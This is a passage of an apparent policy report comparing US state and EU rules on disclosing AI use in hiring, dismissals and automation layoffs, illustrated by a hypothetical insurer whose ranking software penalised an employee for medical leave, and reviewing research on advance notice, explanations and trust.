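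Lawmakers could avoid the question by following credit law and requiring employers to give reasons for every dismissal. This would also end an oddity in Colorado's approach, which entitles an employee to an explanation if a program ranked her last but not if her manager dislikes her. But it would be a much larger change to American employment law than any of these legislatures has attempted.

### What employers in New York City posted

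In *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers for the bias audits and notices that New York City's Local Law 144 requires. They found audits from 18 employers (4.6 percent) and notices from 13 (3.3 percent).

The other employers didn't necessarily break the law. Some may have used no hiring software, and others may have decided that theirs didn't "substantially assist or replace" human judgment, the statute's test for whether a tool is covered. An outsider can't distinguish either group from employers that ignored the law. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance". It is probably a more serious finding than the low counts, because it means the public can't use the postings to measure compliance.

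Auditors compare how often a tool selects people from different groups. If it passes 50 percent of men and 40 percent of women, the ratio is 0.8. A ratio below that is commonly treated as a sign of possible discrimination. Nearly all the audits that did appear reported ratios above 0.8. The tools may have been fair, but an employer with a bad result also has a strong reason to conclude that the law doesn't cover its tool.

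The New York State Comptroller examined the city's enforcement in an audit published in December 2025. The city agency responsible had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of noncompliance. The state's auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, though they did not prove that the law covered each tool. The agency had received only two complaints about hiring software in two years. The low number could mean that every employer complied or that applicants seldom learned that software had assessed them. The auditors' findings make the second explanation more likely.

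### One dismissal under three laws

Calder's employee with the medical leave would learn very different things in Illinois, California and Colorado, assuming each state's law is in force and the managers looked through the program's list before approving it.

In **Illinois**, Calder would have to tell her that it uses AI in discharge decisions, but she might not learn that the software had ranked her or what it based the ranking on. She might learn nothing, because the law covers systems that infer from their inputs how to produce a result. If Calder's program just adds up output and subtracts errors by a fixed formula, Calder could argue that the program isn't AI. The California and Colorado definitions are broader and would probably cover it.

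In **California**, SB 947 would entitle her to a separate written notice when Calder told her about the dismissal, if Calder had relied primarily on the ranking. The notice would have to disclose that reliance, confirm that a person had reviewed and corroborated the result, name someone she could contact, and explain that Calder may not retaliate. It wouldn't have to include her rank or the reasons for it. She could then request a "meaningful, objective description" of her own data. If that description included output by month, she would see the three empty months and could guess what had happened. If Calder decided it had relied mainly on its managers, she would receive no notice.

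In **Colorado**, Calder could hardly deny that a ranking of all 300 employees had affected who was on the list. The law very likely applies to dismissals, because it counts employees among the people it protects and covers decisions that terminate an opportunity. Calder might still argue that the law is about hiring, since it refers to employment that "creates or may create" an employment relationship. The law's exemption for insurance wouldn't help Calder, because it doesn't extend to how insurers treat their own staff.

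If the final rules keep the August draft's requirements, Calder would have to tell her what she scored, what role the managers played and the principal reasons for the decision, such as low output from March to May. She would recognize those as the months she was on leave. Calder would have to tell her this within 30 days of its decision. The federal WARN Act requires 60 days' notice of the layoff, so she should have at least a month to object before her job ends.

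Objecting would still not be simple for her. Colorado's right to correct data covers factual errors but not scores or predictions, and the output figures were true, since she processed no claims in April. The mistake was to treat leave as poor performance, so she would have to request human review, which Calder must offer only "to the extent commercially reasonable". If the reviewer refused to change the result, she couldn't sue under the disclosure law, but she could sue under existing laws on discrimination and medical leave. She would now have a letter from Calder listing the months it had counted against her.

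## What European law requires firms to tell workers

If Calder Mutual's office were in the European Union, the company would have to tell its workers' representatives why it wanted to cut 120 jobs and how it planned to choose whom to lay off. Since the 1970s, employers there have had to give reasons for large layoffs. The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, will also require notices about software that assesses workers, but most of them won't be due until December 2027. The Act has no rule about software that replaces workers.

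The AI Act divides its duties between *providers*, which develop AI systems and put them on the market, and *deployers*, which use them in their work. An employer is usually a deployer.

| Rule | Who must tell whom | What they must tell them | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 26(7) | Employers tell workers and their representatives | That a high-risk system will be used on them | Starts December 2, 2027 |
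| AI Act, Article 26(11) | Deployers tell anyone the system helps decide about | That they are subject to a high-risk system | Starts December 2, 2027 |
| AI Act, Article 86 | Deployers tell a person affected by a decision, on request | The system's role and the main elements of the decision | Applies on paper, but probably to no system yet |
| AI Act, Article 50 | Mostly providers, telling users | That they are dealing with AI or its output | In force since August 2, 2026 |
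| General Data Protection Regulation | Firms tell the people whose data they use | Their data, and the logic of fully automated decisions | In force since 2018 |
| Platform Work Directive | Platforms tell workers and their representatives | How automated systems monitor workers and decide about them | Due in national law by December 2, 2026 |
| Collective Redundancies Directive | Employers tell workers' representatives and a public authority | Reasons, numbers and selection criteria | In force |

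### What the AI Act asks of employers

Articles 26 and 86 apply only to *high-risk systems*. In employment, these are AI systems with uses listed in an annex to the act, including recruitment, promotion, dismissal, performance monitoring, and the allocation of tasks based on a person's behavior or traits. Calder's ranking program is covered if it counts as AI. As in Illinois, it might not if it only applies a fixed formula. In *Algorithmic Bosses Need Workers at the Negotiating Table*, the labor law scholars Aloisi and De Stefano (2026) call this one of the act's gaps.

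A provider can claim an exemption by arguing that a listed system poses no significant risk, for example because it only sorts applications by date. The exemption never covers *profiling*, which means using personal data to evaluate someone automatically, including how well they work. Ranking 300 employees is profiling, so Calder couldn't avoid the duties by showing that its managers made the final decision, although that might work under California's privacy rules.

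**Notice to the workforce.** Paragraph 7 of *Article 26* requires an employer to inform workers' representatives and the affected workers before it uses a high-risk system at work. The employer has to tell them only that they "will be subject to the use of the high-risk AI system". Calder wouldn't have to describe the data or how much weight the ranking carries, and it could wait until the day before launch to tell them. Aloisi and De Stefano object that telling workers shortly before installation gives them no real influence.

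This is a minimum, however. A passage of the act, reproduced in the European Commission's *Recital 92*, leaves in place existing duties to inform and consult workers, some of which are much stronger. In Germany, before an employer can use technology that monitors employees' behavior or performance, it must reach agreement with the works council its employees elect or, failing that, go to arbitration.

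**Notice to the person.** Paragraph 11, as quoted by the compliance firm Blue Note Logic, requires deployers to inform people when a listed system makes decisions about them or "assist[s] in making decisions" about them. This covers job applicants as well as workers. The threshold for assistance is low, close to the one California's legislature removed from SB 947. The paragraph sets no deadline for the notice. A recital adds that the notice should state the system's purpose and the type of decision, and mention the right to an explanation, but recitals only guide interpretation. Police uses fall under a separate data-protection directive.

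Calder's employee would learn the most under Article 86. The Austrian regulator RTR explains in *Deployer obligations* that the article entitles people to a "clear and meaningful explanation" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The right applies when a decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person believes harm their health, safety or fundamental rights. Losing a job because of medical leave should easily qualify.

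But she would have to ask for the explanation, and Article 86 sets no deadline for the answer. Colorado's law requires firms to send an explanation within 30 days, even if nobody requests it. Article 86 also excludes systems that run critical infrastructure, allows exceptions under other EU or national law, and applies only where no other EU law provides the same right.

The penalty for violating Article 86 is also uncertain. It probably depends on each country's law, because the act's list of violations subject to fines of up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover includes Articles 26 and 50 but not Article 86. Agent Liability EU's *EU AI Act Article 86*, however, says those fines apply.

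**Interaction notices.** Article 50 applies whether or not a system is high-risk. Providers must design chatbots and similar systems so that people know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious to a reasonably observant person. The supplier of the chatbot that answers Calder's former employees has this duty, and Calder would have it only if it had built the chatbot itself. Providers of systems that generate text, images, audio or video must also mark the output so that software can detect that it came from AI, unless the system only helps with standard editing.

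Article 50 also requires deployers to tell people when they use AI to read emotions or to sort people by biometric traits. A different article bans emotion recognition at work except for medical or safety reasons. Deployers must disclose deepfakes, with lighter rules for art and satire. They must label AI-written text that they publish to inform the public on matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility. There are exceptions for authorized police work. These duties don't cover private letters, so Calder could have a chatbot write all 120 dismissal letters without telling the recipients.

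### What the Digital Omnibus changed

In July 2026 the EU amended the AI Act through the Digital Omnibus, officially the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). The amendment affects workers almost entirely through a new timetable. It does not change the wording of Articles 26 and 86, and in Article 50 it changes only the paragraph on codes of practice.

The Omnibus postponed Article 26 of the act, so employers won't have to give either notice the article requires before December 2, 2027. The later date of August 2, 2028, applies to AI in regulated products such as medical devices and doesn't affect hiring or dismissal.

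Article 50 kept its original date of August 2, 2026. The Omnibus gave providers of generative systems already on the market until December 2 to start marking output. The law firm Cobalt notes that the Commission has issued guidelines to help firms comply.

It is less clear when Article 86 takes effect. It is in a later chapter that the Omnibus did not postpone, and FPF's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026) confirms that provisions without their own start date still apply from August 2, 2026. So a worker could apparently demand an explanation today.

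She would probably lose. The article that determines which systems are high-risk doesn't apply until December 2027, so an employer could argue that no high-risk systems exist yet. And under the act's transitional rules, reproduced in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*, systems put on the market before the high-risk rules start are covered "only if, as from that date", their design changes significantly. Every system in use in December 2026 would predate those rules, and none could yet meet the condition for being covered. Her lawyer could reply that legislators would have said so if they had wanted to postpone Article 86. That is a fair point about their intent, but the transitional rule would still exclude these systems.

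The same rule could weaken the notices for years after 2027. According to a recital in the Omnibus, the exemption covers a type and model of system, including copies sold later. An employer could install a ranking program in 2029 and have no duties to its workers under the AI Act if the vendor sold the first copy in 2027 and hasn't significantly redesigned the program since. Most vendors update their software often, and some updates will end the exemption, but an employee can hardly tell which ones. Public authorities must comply by August 2030, even for old systems.

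Legislators delayed the requirements because the technical standards and national authorities that firms need for compliance were not ready, and the Omnibus cites both problems. This justifies postponing the testing and documentation of complex systems, but it is a much weaker reason for postponing a one-sentence notice, since an employer doesn't need a technical standard to tell people that it uses a ranking program.

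### Data-protection rights

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) already gives workers some of what the AI Act provides for. Anyone can ask a firm for a copy of the personal data it holds about them, and the firm must normally answer within a month. Calder's employee could use this right to get her output figures and her rank, even if the program played only a small part in the decision.

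Getting an explanation is harder. Article 22 of the GDPR restricts decisions that are based "solely" on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. A firm may make them only if they are necessary for a contract, authorized by law or based on explicit consent, and it must usually let the person contest the result and have a human review it. It must also provide "meaningful information about the logic involved". A firm whose managers sign off on every result will say that these rules don't apply because its decisions aren't solely automated.

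The EU's Court of Justice limited that defense in December 2023. A lender had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, gave her a low score. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method but withheld the details as a trade secret. It argued that only the lender made a decision. The Court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, only the lender would have to explain the score, and it wouldn't have the information to do so.

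Calder's managers approved the program's list without changing a name, which looks very much like drawing strongly on it. An employer might object that the ruling was about scores from an outside company, whereas an employer with its own program has all the information and can be held responsible for the final decision. But the Court read "decision" broadly, and managers who merely approve a list add little human judgment, whoever wrote the software. Calder would have a much better argument if its managers had examined each case and rejected 40 of the 120 names.

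A second ruling, from February 2025, settled much of what an explanation must contain. A mobile phone company in Austria had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The Court held that the customer was entitled to know the procedure and principles actually applied to their data, in a form they could understand, and that a complex formula alone wasn't enough. It suggested that a firm might instead explain to what extent different data would have led to a different result.

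For Calder's employee, such an explanation could be one sentence saying that with normal output from March to May, she would have ranked 140th instead of 290th and kept her job. That would expose the mistake about her leave more clearly than a list of factors or the program's source code. If a firm claims that an explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must give the information to the data-protection authority or the court, which weighs the firm's interests against the person's.

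People can sue for compensation when a firm violates these rights, and regulators can fine it up to €20 million or 4 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. But once managers genuinely review a ranking, the employee can still get a copy of her data and has no right to the reasons. Article 86 of the AI Act is meant for that situation, because it covers decisions that people make based on a system's output.

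### Platform workers

EU law requires the most detailed disclosures for people who find work through an app, such as couriers and drivers. The Platform Work Directive, adopted in 2024, requires digital labor platforms to disclose any automated system that monitors these workers or that "takes or supports" important decisions about them, such as who gets a job and what it pays. Platforms must explain what data each system uses and the main factors in its decisions, along with their relative importance. They must give workers this information by their first working day, and worker representatives and labor authorities can obtain it too.

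If a platform suspends a courier's account, it must give her written reasons no later than the day the suspension takes effect. She can discuss the decision with a contact person and ask for a review, and the platform then has two weeks to reply. A human must make any decision to suspend or close an account. The directive covers systems that use fixed formulas as well as AI, and most of these rights extend to self-employed workers.

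A directive binds governments, which have to write it into national law. The deadline was December 2, 2026 (MindLounge, *Is the algorithm your boss?*, 2026). Two days earlier, Human Rights Watch was still urging member states to pass the necessary laws (*EU*, 2026). In a country that hasn't passed them, a courier generally can't enforce the directive against a private platform. She could ask a court to interpret existing national law in line with the directive, or sue the government for losses the delay caused her.

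Conventional employees don't have these rights, even if their work is much the same. A courier whose route and pay depend on an app may be entitled to know how the app weighs her speed against her ratings. A permanent warehouse employee scheduled by similar software has to rely on the GDPR and, from 2027, the AI Act.

### When software replaces a department

None of these laws would make Calder disclose that its claims system had taken over the work of 120 people, because the system makes decisions about insurance claims, not about claims handlers. If it also timed the handlers or assigned cases based on their past performance, Calder would eventually have to tell them so, but the notice would describe the monitoring and not the plan to replace them.

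Article 50 of the AI Act would require the call center that cut 370 jobs to tell every caller that a voice assistant is answering, but the Act gives no rights to the agents who used to answer those calls.

A reasonable explanation for this is that legislators wrote the AI Act largely as a product-safety law, to protect people's health, safety and fundamental rights from systems that malfunction or discriminate. A claims system that does neither violates nobody's rights in that sense, even if people lose their jobs because of it. Layoffs fall under labor law, and European labor law offers more here than the American WARN Act.

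Directive 2002/14/EC, which the AI Act expressly preserves, can apply before an employer has decided on any layoffs. Each member state must apply it either to firms with at least 50 employees or to workplaces with at least 20. Covered employers must inform and consult workers' representatives about decisions likely to lead to substantial changes in how work is organized. Installing a system that drafts payment decisions in place of claims handlers should count as such a change.

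The Collective Redundancies Directive (98/59/EC) applies once an employer contemplates large cuts for reasons unrelated to the individual workers. Member states choose between two thresholds. The first varies with the size of the workplace and is 30 dismissals within 30 days where at least 300 people work. The second is 20 dismissals within 90 days at a workplace of any size. Calder's 120 cuts far exceed both. Under the federal WARN Act, the same office could lay off 98 people without notice, as long as it didn't close a whole unit.

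The employer must consult workers' representatives in good time and try to reach an agreement on avoiding or reducing the cuts and on softening their effects, for example through retraining. It must tell the representatives in writing why it plans the cuts, how many workers and which categories they would affect, over what period they would happen, and what criteria it proposes for selecting people. It must send a copy of this information to a public authority, and the dismissals normally can't take effect until 30 days after the employer notifies that authority of them.

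Although the law doesn't mention AI, Calder would have to disclose the claims system as a reason for the cuts and the ranking program as part of its selection criteria. The representatives would see those criteria before anyone lost a job, in time to object that the program counted medical leave as low output. Because every employer making large cuts has to give reasons, none can complain, as the Silicon Valley Leadership Group did in California, that the law singles out automation.

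The directive doesn't define how specific the employer's reasons must be, so an employer could write "economic conditions", as some have in New York. But New York's forms go to an office that rarely follows up, while European representatives receive the reasons during a negotiation. They can hardly propose alternatives to the cuts without knowing whether software will do the work, and the employer must give them "all relevant information" they need to make constructive proposals. Refusing can be expensive, because German courts have treated dismissals as void when the employer failed to consult properly first.

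The directive also doesn't require firms to state AI's exact share of the layoffs. The call center could name both falling demand and its new voice assistant as reasons without deciding whether the assistant accounts for 270 jobs or 300. Workers' representatives can negotiate on that basis, but statisticians can't use it to work out how many jobs AI replaced.

Employers may also consult representatives only after making the most important decision. In a 2009 case about a Fujitsu Siemens factory in Finland, the Court of Justice held that the duty to consult begins once a strategic or commercial decision compels the employer to contemplate layoffs. If Calder buys the claims system expecting to do without 120 people, it must start consulting then, but it will already have made the purchase. Representatives would have to rely on Directive 2002/14 for any say in the purchase.

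Gradual automation can fall outside the directive. In a country that uses the first threshold, a call center with 1,000 employees could dismiss 25 agents every five weeks and eliminate 250 jobs in a year without reaching 30 dismissals in any 30 days. The second threshold would cover these dismissals, since any 90 days would include at least 50. Neither threshold applies to an employer that cuts jobs by not replacing people who leave.

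The directive's largest omission is that it doesn't require authorities to tell the public the reasons for layoffs. It also doesn't require anyone to tell individual workers, although their representatives usually will. European authorities already receive a written reason for nearly every large layoff. If they asked employers to choose from a standard list that included automation, and published the totals, they would have much of the information American legislators are trying to obtain with new laws. Employers would be no more likely to answer honestly than they are in New York unless someone checked, but the representatives who negotiated over the cuts would be unusually well placed to notice a false answer.

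### The Quality Jobs Act

The European Commission, which drafts EU laws, is preparing a proposal called the Quality Jobs Act. Its *Commission opens second-phase consultation on Quality Jobs Act* (2026) lists algorithmic management, the use of software to do a manager's work, as one of five priorities. The aim is to make automated decisions more transparent and protect employees from excessive monitoring. Teraz.sk's *Odborári žiadajú EK prepracovať zákon o kvalitných pracovných miestach* (2026) reports that the Commission was expected to publish the proposal on December 15 and that trade unions were already asking it to rewrite the text.

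The main proposal would give ordinary employees rights similar to those platform workers now have. Parliament called for such a directive in December 2025, covering transparency, human oversight and consultation. Aloisi and De Stefano want workers to know which systems their employer uses and what data and criteria influence important decisions. They would also require employers to assess the risks before installing a system and to suspend it if it proves harmful. They cite an October 2026 survey in which 42 percent of small and medium-sized EU companies said they already used AI or algorithmic management, so the directive would affect far more people than the platform directive does.

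Employers doubt that Europe needs more legislation. The employers' federation BusinessEurope considers job quality in Europe generally good and warns that excessive regulation could harm competitiveness, according to *Towards a quality jobs act*, a briefing for members of the European Parliament (Pape, 2026). Overlapping duties are one concern. By 2028, an employer that uses AI to rank its staff before a large layoff could have to give notices under the AI Act, the GDPR and the Collective Redundancies Directive, each with different contents and recipients. A new law could increase this overlap, or it could let employers satisfy several duties with one document. The Commission has undertaken to consider simplification as well as new protections, according to a record from the EU's advisory committee of employers, unions and civil-society groups (EESC, 2026).

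When the Commission opened the second consultation in July, the European Trade Union Confederation complained in a statement published by industriAll Europe that many of the options were non-legislative. It wants binding rules, including a right to challenge and overturn automated decisions. Supporters also argue that involving workers needn't cost employers much. Aloisi and De Stefano point to an experiment by the OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries, in which consulting workers improved the quality of jobs and preserved the productivity gains from new technology. But only three German firms took part, and Germany has a long tradition of works councils, so the result may not carry over to countries where employers seldom consult workers.

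Rules on algorithmic management would help the employee whom Calder's program ranked 290th. They wouldn't necessarily require her employer to tell her colleagues that the claims system had replaced them, because that system doesn't manage workers. The part of the initiative on fair digital and green transitions is more relevant to those colleagues. Pape writes that the Commission could use it to involve workers earlier in companies' decisions, in connection with the existing directives on consultation and collective redundancies. A duty to name automation among the reasons for a layoff would fit there, though none of the published options seems to include one.

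Any change is likely to be slow. The Commission proposed the Platform Work Directive in December 2021, Parliament and the member states adopted it almost three years later, and governments then had two years to write it into national law. If the Quality Jobs Act takes as long, employers won't have to comply until the end of 2031.

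## What workers gain from being told the reason

If California's new law starts in January as expected, a phone agent who loses her job to a voice assistant will learn from a letter that her job will end in 60 days and that software is a large part of the reason. Employers there already had to give 60 days' notice, so only the reason is new. Economists have good evidence on the value of early notice but almost none on the value of learning the cause.

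### What early notice is worth

The best evidence comes from Sweden, where many collective agreements give white-collar workers with ten years' service an extra six months' notice if they are over 55. *Mandatory notice and layoff, job search, and efficiency* (Cederlöf, Fredriksson and colleagues, 2024) compares workers just above and just below that age, using records of layoffs from 2005 to 2016. People aged 54 and 56 are otherwise much alike, so a sudden difference at 55 is probably due to the longer notice.

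Workers just under 55 got about 6.7 months' notice, and those just over it got 2.6 months more. The difference was smaller than six months partly because some employers paid extra severance instead. The older group stayed at their old firms 1.3 months longer, but their time out of work was shorter by almost as much, so they started new jobs no later than the younger group did. They also took a smaller average pay cut in their new jobs, 6.1 percent compared with 9.3 percent, although this gap closed within two years. The longer entitlement was worth about 1.6 months' pay in total, and more than half of that came from less time out of work.

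Advance notice seems to help because people find jobs more easily while they still have one. For the same amount of searching, employed workers were roughly 12 to 25 percent more likely to find a job than unemployed ones. Cederlöf and colleagues estimated that one more month of notice cut the time out of work by 0.6 months and raised pay in the next job by 1.7 percent. By contrast, extra severance of about a month's pay lengthened the time out of work by 1.5 months and had no clear effect on later pay.

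Employers bear a cost, because workers were about a third less productive after receiving notice. The study still found that the longer notice raised total production by about 30 percent of a month's pay per worker.

These gains came from having more time, not from learning the cause. Two colleagues aged 54 and 56 in the same layoff had the same chance to find out why their firm was cutting jobs, but the older one did better because she had more time.

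The California legislature cut the notice that SB 951 would give workers displaced by automation from 90 days in the first draft to 60. If the Swedish estimates held for a phone agent who earns $52,000 a year, the extra month would be worth about $2,600 to her from less time out of work, and perhaps another $900 from higher pay during her first year in a new job. The estimates may not hold exactly, because the Swedish workers already had months of notice, and an extra month could well matter more to someone who starts with two.

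### What the words "because of AI" add

No study seems to have compared workers who were told that AI caused their layoff with similar workers who got the same notice without a reason. But we can still work out when knowing the reason would be useful.

The phone agent can look for the same kind of job elsewhere or train for a different one. The table gives invented figures for her three-year earnings after any training costs.

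| Her choice | If other firms keep hiring phone agents | If software takes over the work everywhere |
|---|---|---|
| Look for the same job | $150,000 | $90,000 |
| Retrain | $130,000 | $120,000 |

Retraining is the better choice if she thinks the chance that software will take over is above 40 percent. Suppose she would have put the chance at 30 percent, and learning the cause of her own layoff reasonably raises her estimate to 60 percent. She retrains, and on average she is $10,000 better off than if she had kept looking for phone work.

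The same sentence could easily be worth nothing. An agent who spent the spring correcting the voice assistant's answers may already put the chance at 50 percent, and she would retrain regardless of the letter. An agent who can't afford to stop working for a course can't act on the reason. If an employer blamed AI for cuts caused by falling demand, an agent might retrain when the true chance was still 30 percent, and lose $5,000 on average. So the value of the reason to a worker depends on whether firms report it truthfully and on what else she could do.

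The Swedish study hints that notice and reasons help workers more together than separately. Longer notice seemed to make workers less likely to change occupation, though the estimate was imprecise. Cederlöf and colleagues treat this as a good sign, and for most workers it probably is. But a phone agent who doesn't know that AI caused the layoff could use the extra time to find another job that software will soon do.

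Knowing the cause can also help workers bargain, if they have someone to bargain for them. A union that knows a voice assistant is coming can ask for retraining, a slower introduction, or first claim on jobs checking the assistant's work. An agent without a union who learns the reason for her layoff at the same time as the date has very little to offer her employer in return.

Learning that AI caused a layoff will seldom give a worker grounds to sue, because American employers may generally replace workers with software. But a false explanation might help her in a discrimination case. Suppose a call center tells a 58-year-old agent that an AI assistant has taken over her work, then hires a 25-year-old to answer the same calls. A jury may treat the false explanation as evidence of a hidden motive, and she would have the explanation in writing.

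### Whether people are owed a reason

A worker might be owed a reason even if it doesn't make her any richer. The philosopher Kate Vredenburgh makes the most developed case for this in *The Right to Explanation*. Following T. M. Scanlon, she treats a right as a limit on what decision-makers may do. Such a limit is justified if it protects an important and widespread interest from a real threat, does so better than the alternatives would, and isn't too burdensome.

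Vredenburgh argues that people have an interest in "informed self-advocacy", which is the ability to have a say in the rules that govern them, plan their lives around those rules, and hold decision-makers to account for mistakes. These abilities matter most in hierarchies that people can't realistically avoid, and secrecy undermines all of them. Her examples include teachers in Washington, D.C., whose schools used a complex scoring model in deciding whom to fire. The teachers couldn't find anyone to explain the scores.

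Evidence that something went wrong is often not enough for a person to challenge a decision. Vredenburgh describes Kyle Behm, a job applicant with bipolar disorder whom several employers rejected after personality tests. A friend told him he had scored "red", the lowest result. His father, a retired lawyer, saw that this might be discrimination and filed a complaint. Most applicants with the same information would not have recognized possible discrimination, because they wouldn't have known why the employer thought the test was relevant.

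She asks fairly little of decision-makers. They would have to describe their rules in general terms, say why the rules are appropriate, and tell people what generally helps someone meet them. They wouldn't have to reveal their private motives or write a separate account for each person. She points to an Australian program that looked for welfare overpayments by assuming that people earned their income evenly through the year. It sent many mistaken debt notices to people with seasonal work. Once campaigners had publicized the method, people could correct the mistakes without an explanation of their own case.

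The employee whom Calder Mutual's program ranked 290th out of 300 is in much the same position. Calder could tell all its staff that the program averages each person's output over twelve months, including any months on leave. Everyone who had taken leave would see the problem. But she would need to see her own data to find an error that affected only her, for instance if the program had credited her claims to a colleague.

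The argument fits the phone agent less well. She broke no rule, her record has no mistake to correct, and nothing she could have done differently would have kept the job open. She still has an interest in planning what to do next and in having a say before her employer decides. A notice that arrives after the decision is final comes too late to give her that say.

Vredenburgh says that the argument applies to opaque bureaucracies as much as to opaque software. A phone agent who lost her job because the call center moved abroad has the same interest in knowing why as one replaced by AI. The argument therefore supports requiring employers to give reasons for every large layoff, as European law does, more than it supports a special duty to disclose automation. Even the broader requirement goes further than Vredenburgh does, since she leaves open how many employment decisions require an explanation.

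Being told the reason for a decision can help people judge whether to appeal it, and Vredenburgh argues that an appeals process is no use to people who don't know whether they should. She accepts that a reason is of limited use to someone who can't challenge the decision. For example, an explanation of why the state denied someone's benefits can't overturn the denial if there is no appeals process.

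The phone agent can't reverse her layoff, but she can still use the reason for it to plan. Calder's employee gains much less from an explanation she can't act on, because she can't infer much about her next employer from how Calder treats medical leave. Her best hope might be to compare explanations with her colleagues. If 15 others who took leave received the same one, a union representative or a regulator could recognize the pattern and hold Calder accountable for every case.

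Some philosophers doubt that explanations are the right thing to demand. Karlan and Kugelberg (*No right to an explanation*, 2025) argue that a general right to an explanation is often unnecessary, unfeasible or poorly targeted. Taylor (*Explanation and The Right to Explanation*, 2023) argues that the explanations people want may be impossible to get from automated systems, and recommends judging those systems by their outcomes.

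An outcome test could work well at Calder. Suppose 20 of the 300 employees had taken medical leave, and 16 of them were among the 120 whom the firm laid off. The firm would have laid off 80 percent of those who took leave, compared with 37 percent of everyone else (104 of 280). An auditor could see from this that something was wrong without understanding the program, and no employee would have to complain first. But at the rate for everyone else, about 7 of the 20 would have lost their jobs anyway. None of the 16 could learn from the audit whether she is one of those 7, and she needs to know that to decide whether to fight for her job.

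### How people take bad news at work

Explanations may also change how people feel about a loss and what they do about it. *Employee Theft as a Reaction to Underpayment Inequity* (Greenberg, 1990), a well-known field study, followed three factories of a company that had lost two large contracts. The company cut pay at two of them by 15 percent for ten weeks. At one, the president spent 90 minutes with the workers, showed them charts of the firm's finances, repeatedly said he was sorry, and took questions for about an hour. At the other, a vice president spoke for about 15 minutes and didn't apologize.

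Greenberg measured theft by the share of tools and supplies that the company could not account for. During the pay cut, that share was 5.7 percent at the factory with the long meeting and 8.9 percent at the one with the short meeting. At the third factory, where pay stayed the same, it was 3.7 percent. Twelve of the 52 workers still at the short-meeting factory quit during those weeks, compared with one worker at the other two factories combined.

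In this study, which people often cite to show that explanations help, workers at both factories learned that lost contracts were the cause, even those who heard the vice president's talk. The meetings differed in detail, in remorse and in who spoke, and Greenberg could not separate these effects. Only one factory received each approach, so some other difference between the factories might also explain the results. If the study applies to layoff notices at all, a single line reading "This notice is for a technology displacement" looks much more like the vice president's talk than the president's. The president could also promise that there would be no layoffs and that pay would recover in ten weeks, reassurances that a firm replacing 270 people with software can't give.

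Fair treatment seems to matter when people lose their jobs. Lind, Greenberg and colleagues (2000), in *The winding road from employee to complainant*, interviewed 996 recently fired or laid-off workers. Whether they made a wrongful-termination claim depended most on how they felt their employer had treated them at the end and how much they expected to win. Follow-up interviews with 163 of them four months later suggested that their feelings about how they were treated led to the claims, rather than the reverse.

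Employers may avoid lawsuits by being considerate, but it is less clear that workers benefit. A kind explanation saves a worker time and money if it stops her from pursuing a hopeless claim, but helps only the employer if it stops her from pursuing a good one. A decision notice could also both discourage and encourage a lawsuit. Calder's employee might feel better treated because the firm was open with her, but also expect to win more because the notice showed that the program had penalized her for medical leave.

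*Psychological reactions to human versus robotic job replacement* (Granulo, Fuchs and Puntoni, 2019) provides the closest evidence on AI itself. In one set of experiments, participants imagined a company about to replace its staff with either new employees or robots. Reynolds (2019) reports in *People prefer their jobs to be taken by robots, not other workers* that 67 percent of those who imagined watching from outside preferred that new employees take the jobs, compared with 40 percent of those who imagined losing their own job.

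Granulo and colleagues attribute the reversal to people's sense of their own worth. Losing a job to another person hurts it by suggesting that the other person is better at the job, while few people compare themselves with a machine in that way. But participants also saw robots as a greater threat to their economic future. The Technical University of Munich's *Employees less upset at being replaced by robots than by other people* (2019) adds that the same effects appeared among people who had recently become unemployed.

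This suggests that a phone agent who learns that software took her job might blame herself less and worry more about the years ahead. Both reactions could be good for her if they are accurate. The worry is a reason to retrain, and the researchers recommend teaching new skills to people in her position, but it is cruel to cause the worry without offering training. The experiments don't quite match her situation because they compared being replaced by a robot with being replaced by another person. If her employer hadn't given AI as the cause, she would probably have been told "restructuring", and nobody knows whether people find that easier or harder to accept than AI.

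### When disclosure lowers trust

Firms that disclose using AI may lose some of their workers' trust. *Being honest about using AI at work makes people trust you less* (Schilke and Reimann, 2025) describes 13 experiments with more than 5,000 participants, including students, hiring managers and investors. Participants consistently placed less trust in someone who disclosed using AI than in someone who didn't. Trust fell whether the disclosure was voluntary or mandatory, according to a summary in the newsletter of the journal that published the research (OBHDP, 2025), so a law that makes every employer disclose would not necessarily prevent the loss of trust.

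*How Does AI Disclosure Shape Trust?*, a 2026 follow-up by Schilke and Reimann, traces the loss of trust to three impressions. Work done with AI seems less normal, the person who did it seems less committed, and the result seems less like an expression of that person's own judgment. In their example, a manager says she used ChatGPT to shortlist job candidates. Her team may suspect that she avoided the work of judging people herself, even if the tool made her faster and more objective.

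These experiments don't show that decision notices harm workers, because they measured how much people trusted someone, and trust is good for a worker only if the employer deserves it. Calder's employee had good reason to distrust the ranking, so a notice that made her suspicious would have helped her. But where the software is fair and accurate, the same suspicion could lead to pointless disputes and make staff less willing to share information with their managers.

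The penalty gives firms another motive to keep quiet. Schilke and Reimann found that trust fell most when other people exposed someone's hidden use of AI. But as with a false answer on New York's layoff form, that threat deters a firm only if exposure is likely. The wording of a notice may also matter. A study of news readers, *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* (2026), compared several ways of disclosing AI use and found that not all of them lowered trust, though news readers have much less at stake than someone losing her job.

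### Notices that nobody reads

In *More Than You Wanted to Know* (2014), the law professors Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider argued that mandatory disclosure usually fails, in fields from mortgages to medical consent. For it to work, lawmakers must choose the right information, firms must present it clearly, and people must read it, understand it and use it to decide better. Most people skip the forms, and each new form leaves less attention for the others. Legislators keep requiring disclosure anyway, because it costs the government little and lets them appear to have dealt with a problem.

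Part of this criticism closely fits California, where the legislature removed the right of first bid from SB 951 and kept the notice. The claim that nobody reads disclosures is less convincing for layoff notices, since people read a letter ending their job more carefully than the terms of a credit card. Even so, the phone agent may receive that letter along with a severance agreement, a notice about her health coverage and instructions for claiming unemployment benefits. Decision notices are more likely to be ignored, because workers will soon stop noticing them if every employer announces that it "may use automated tools".

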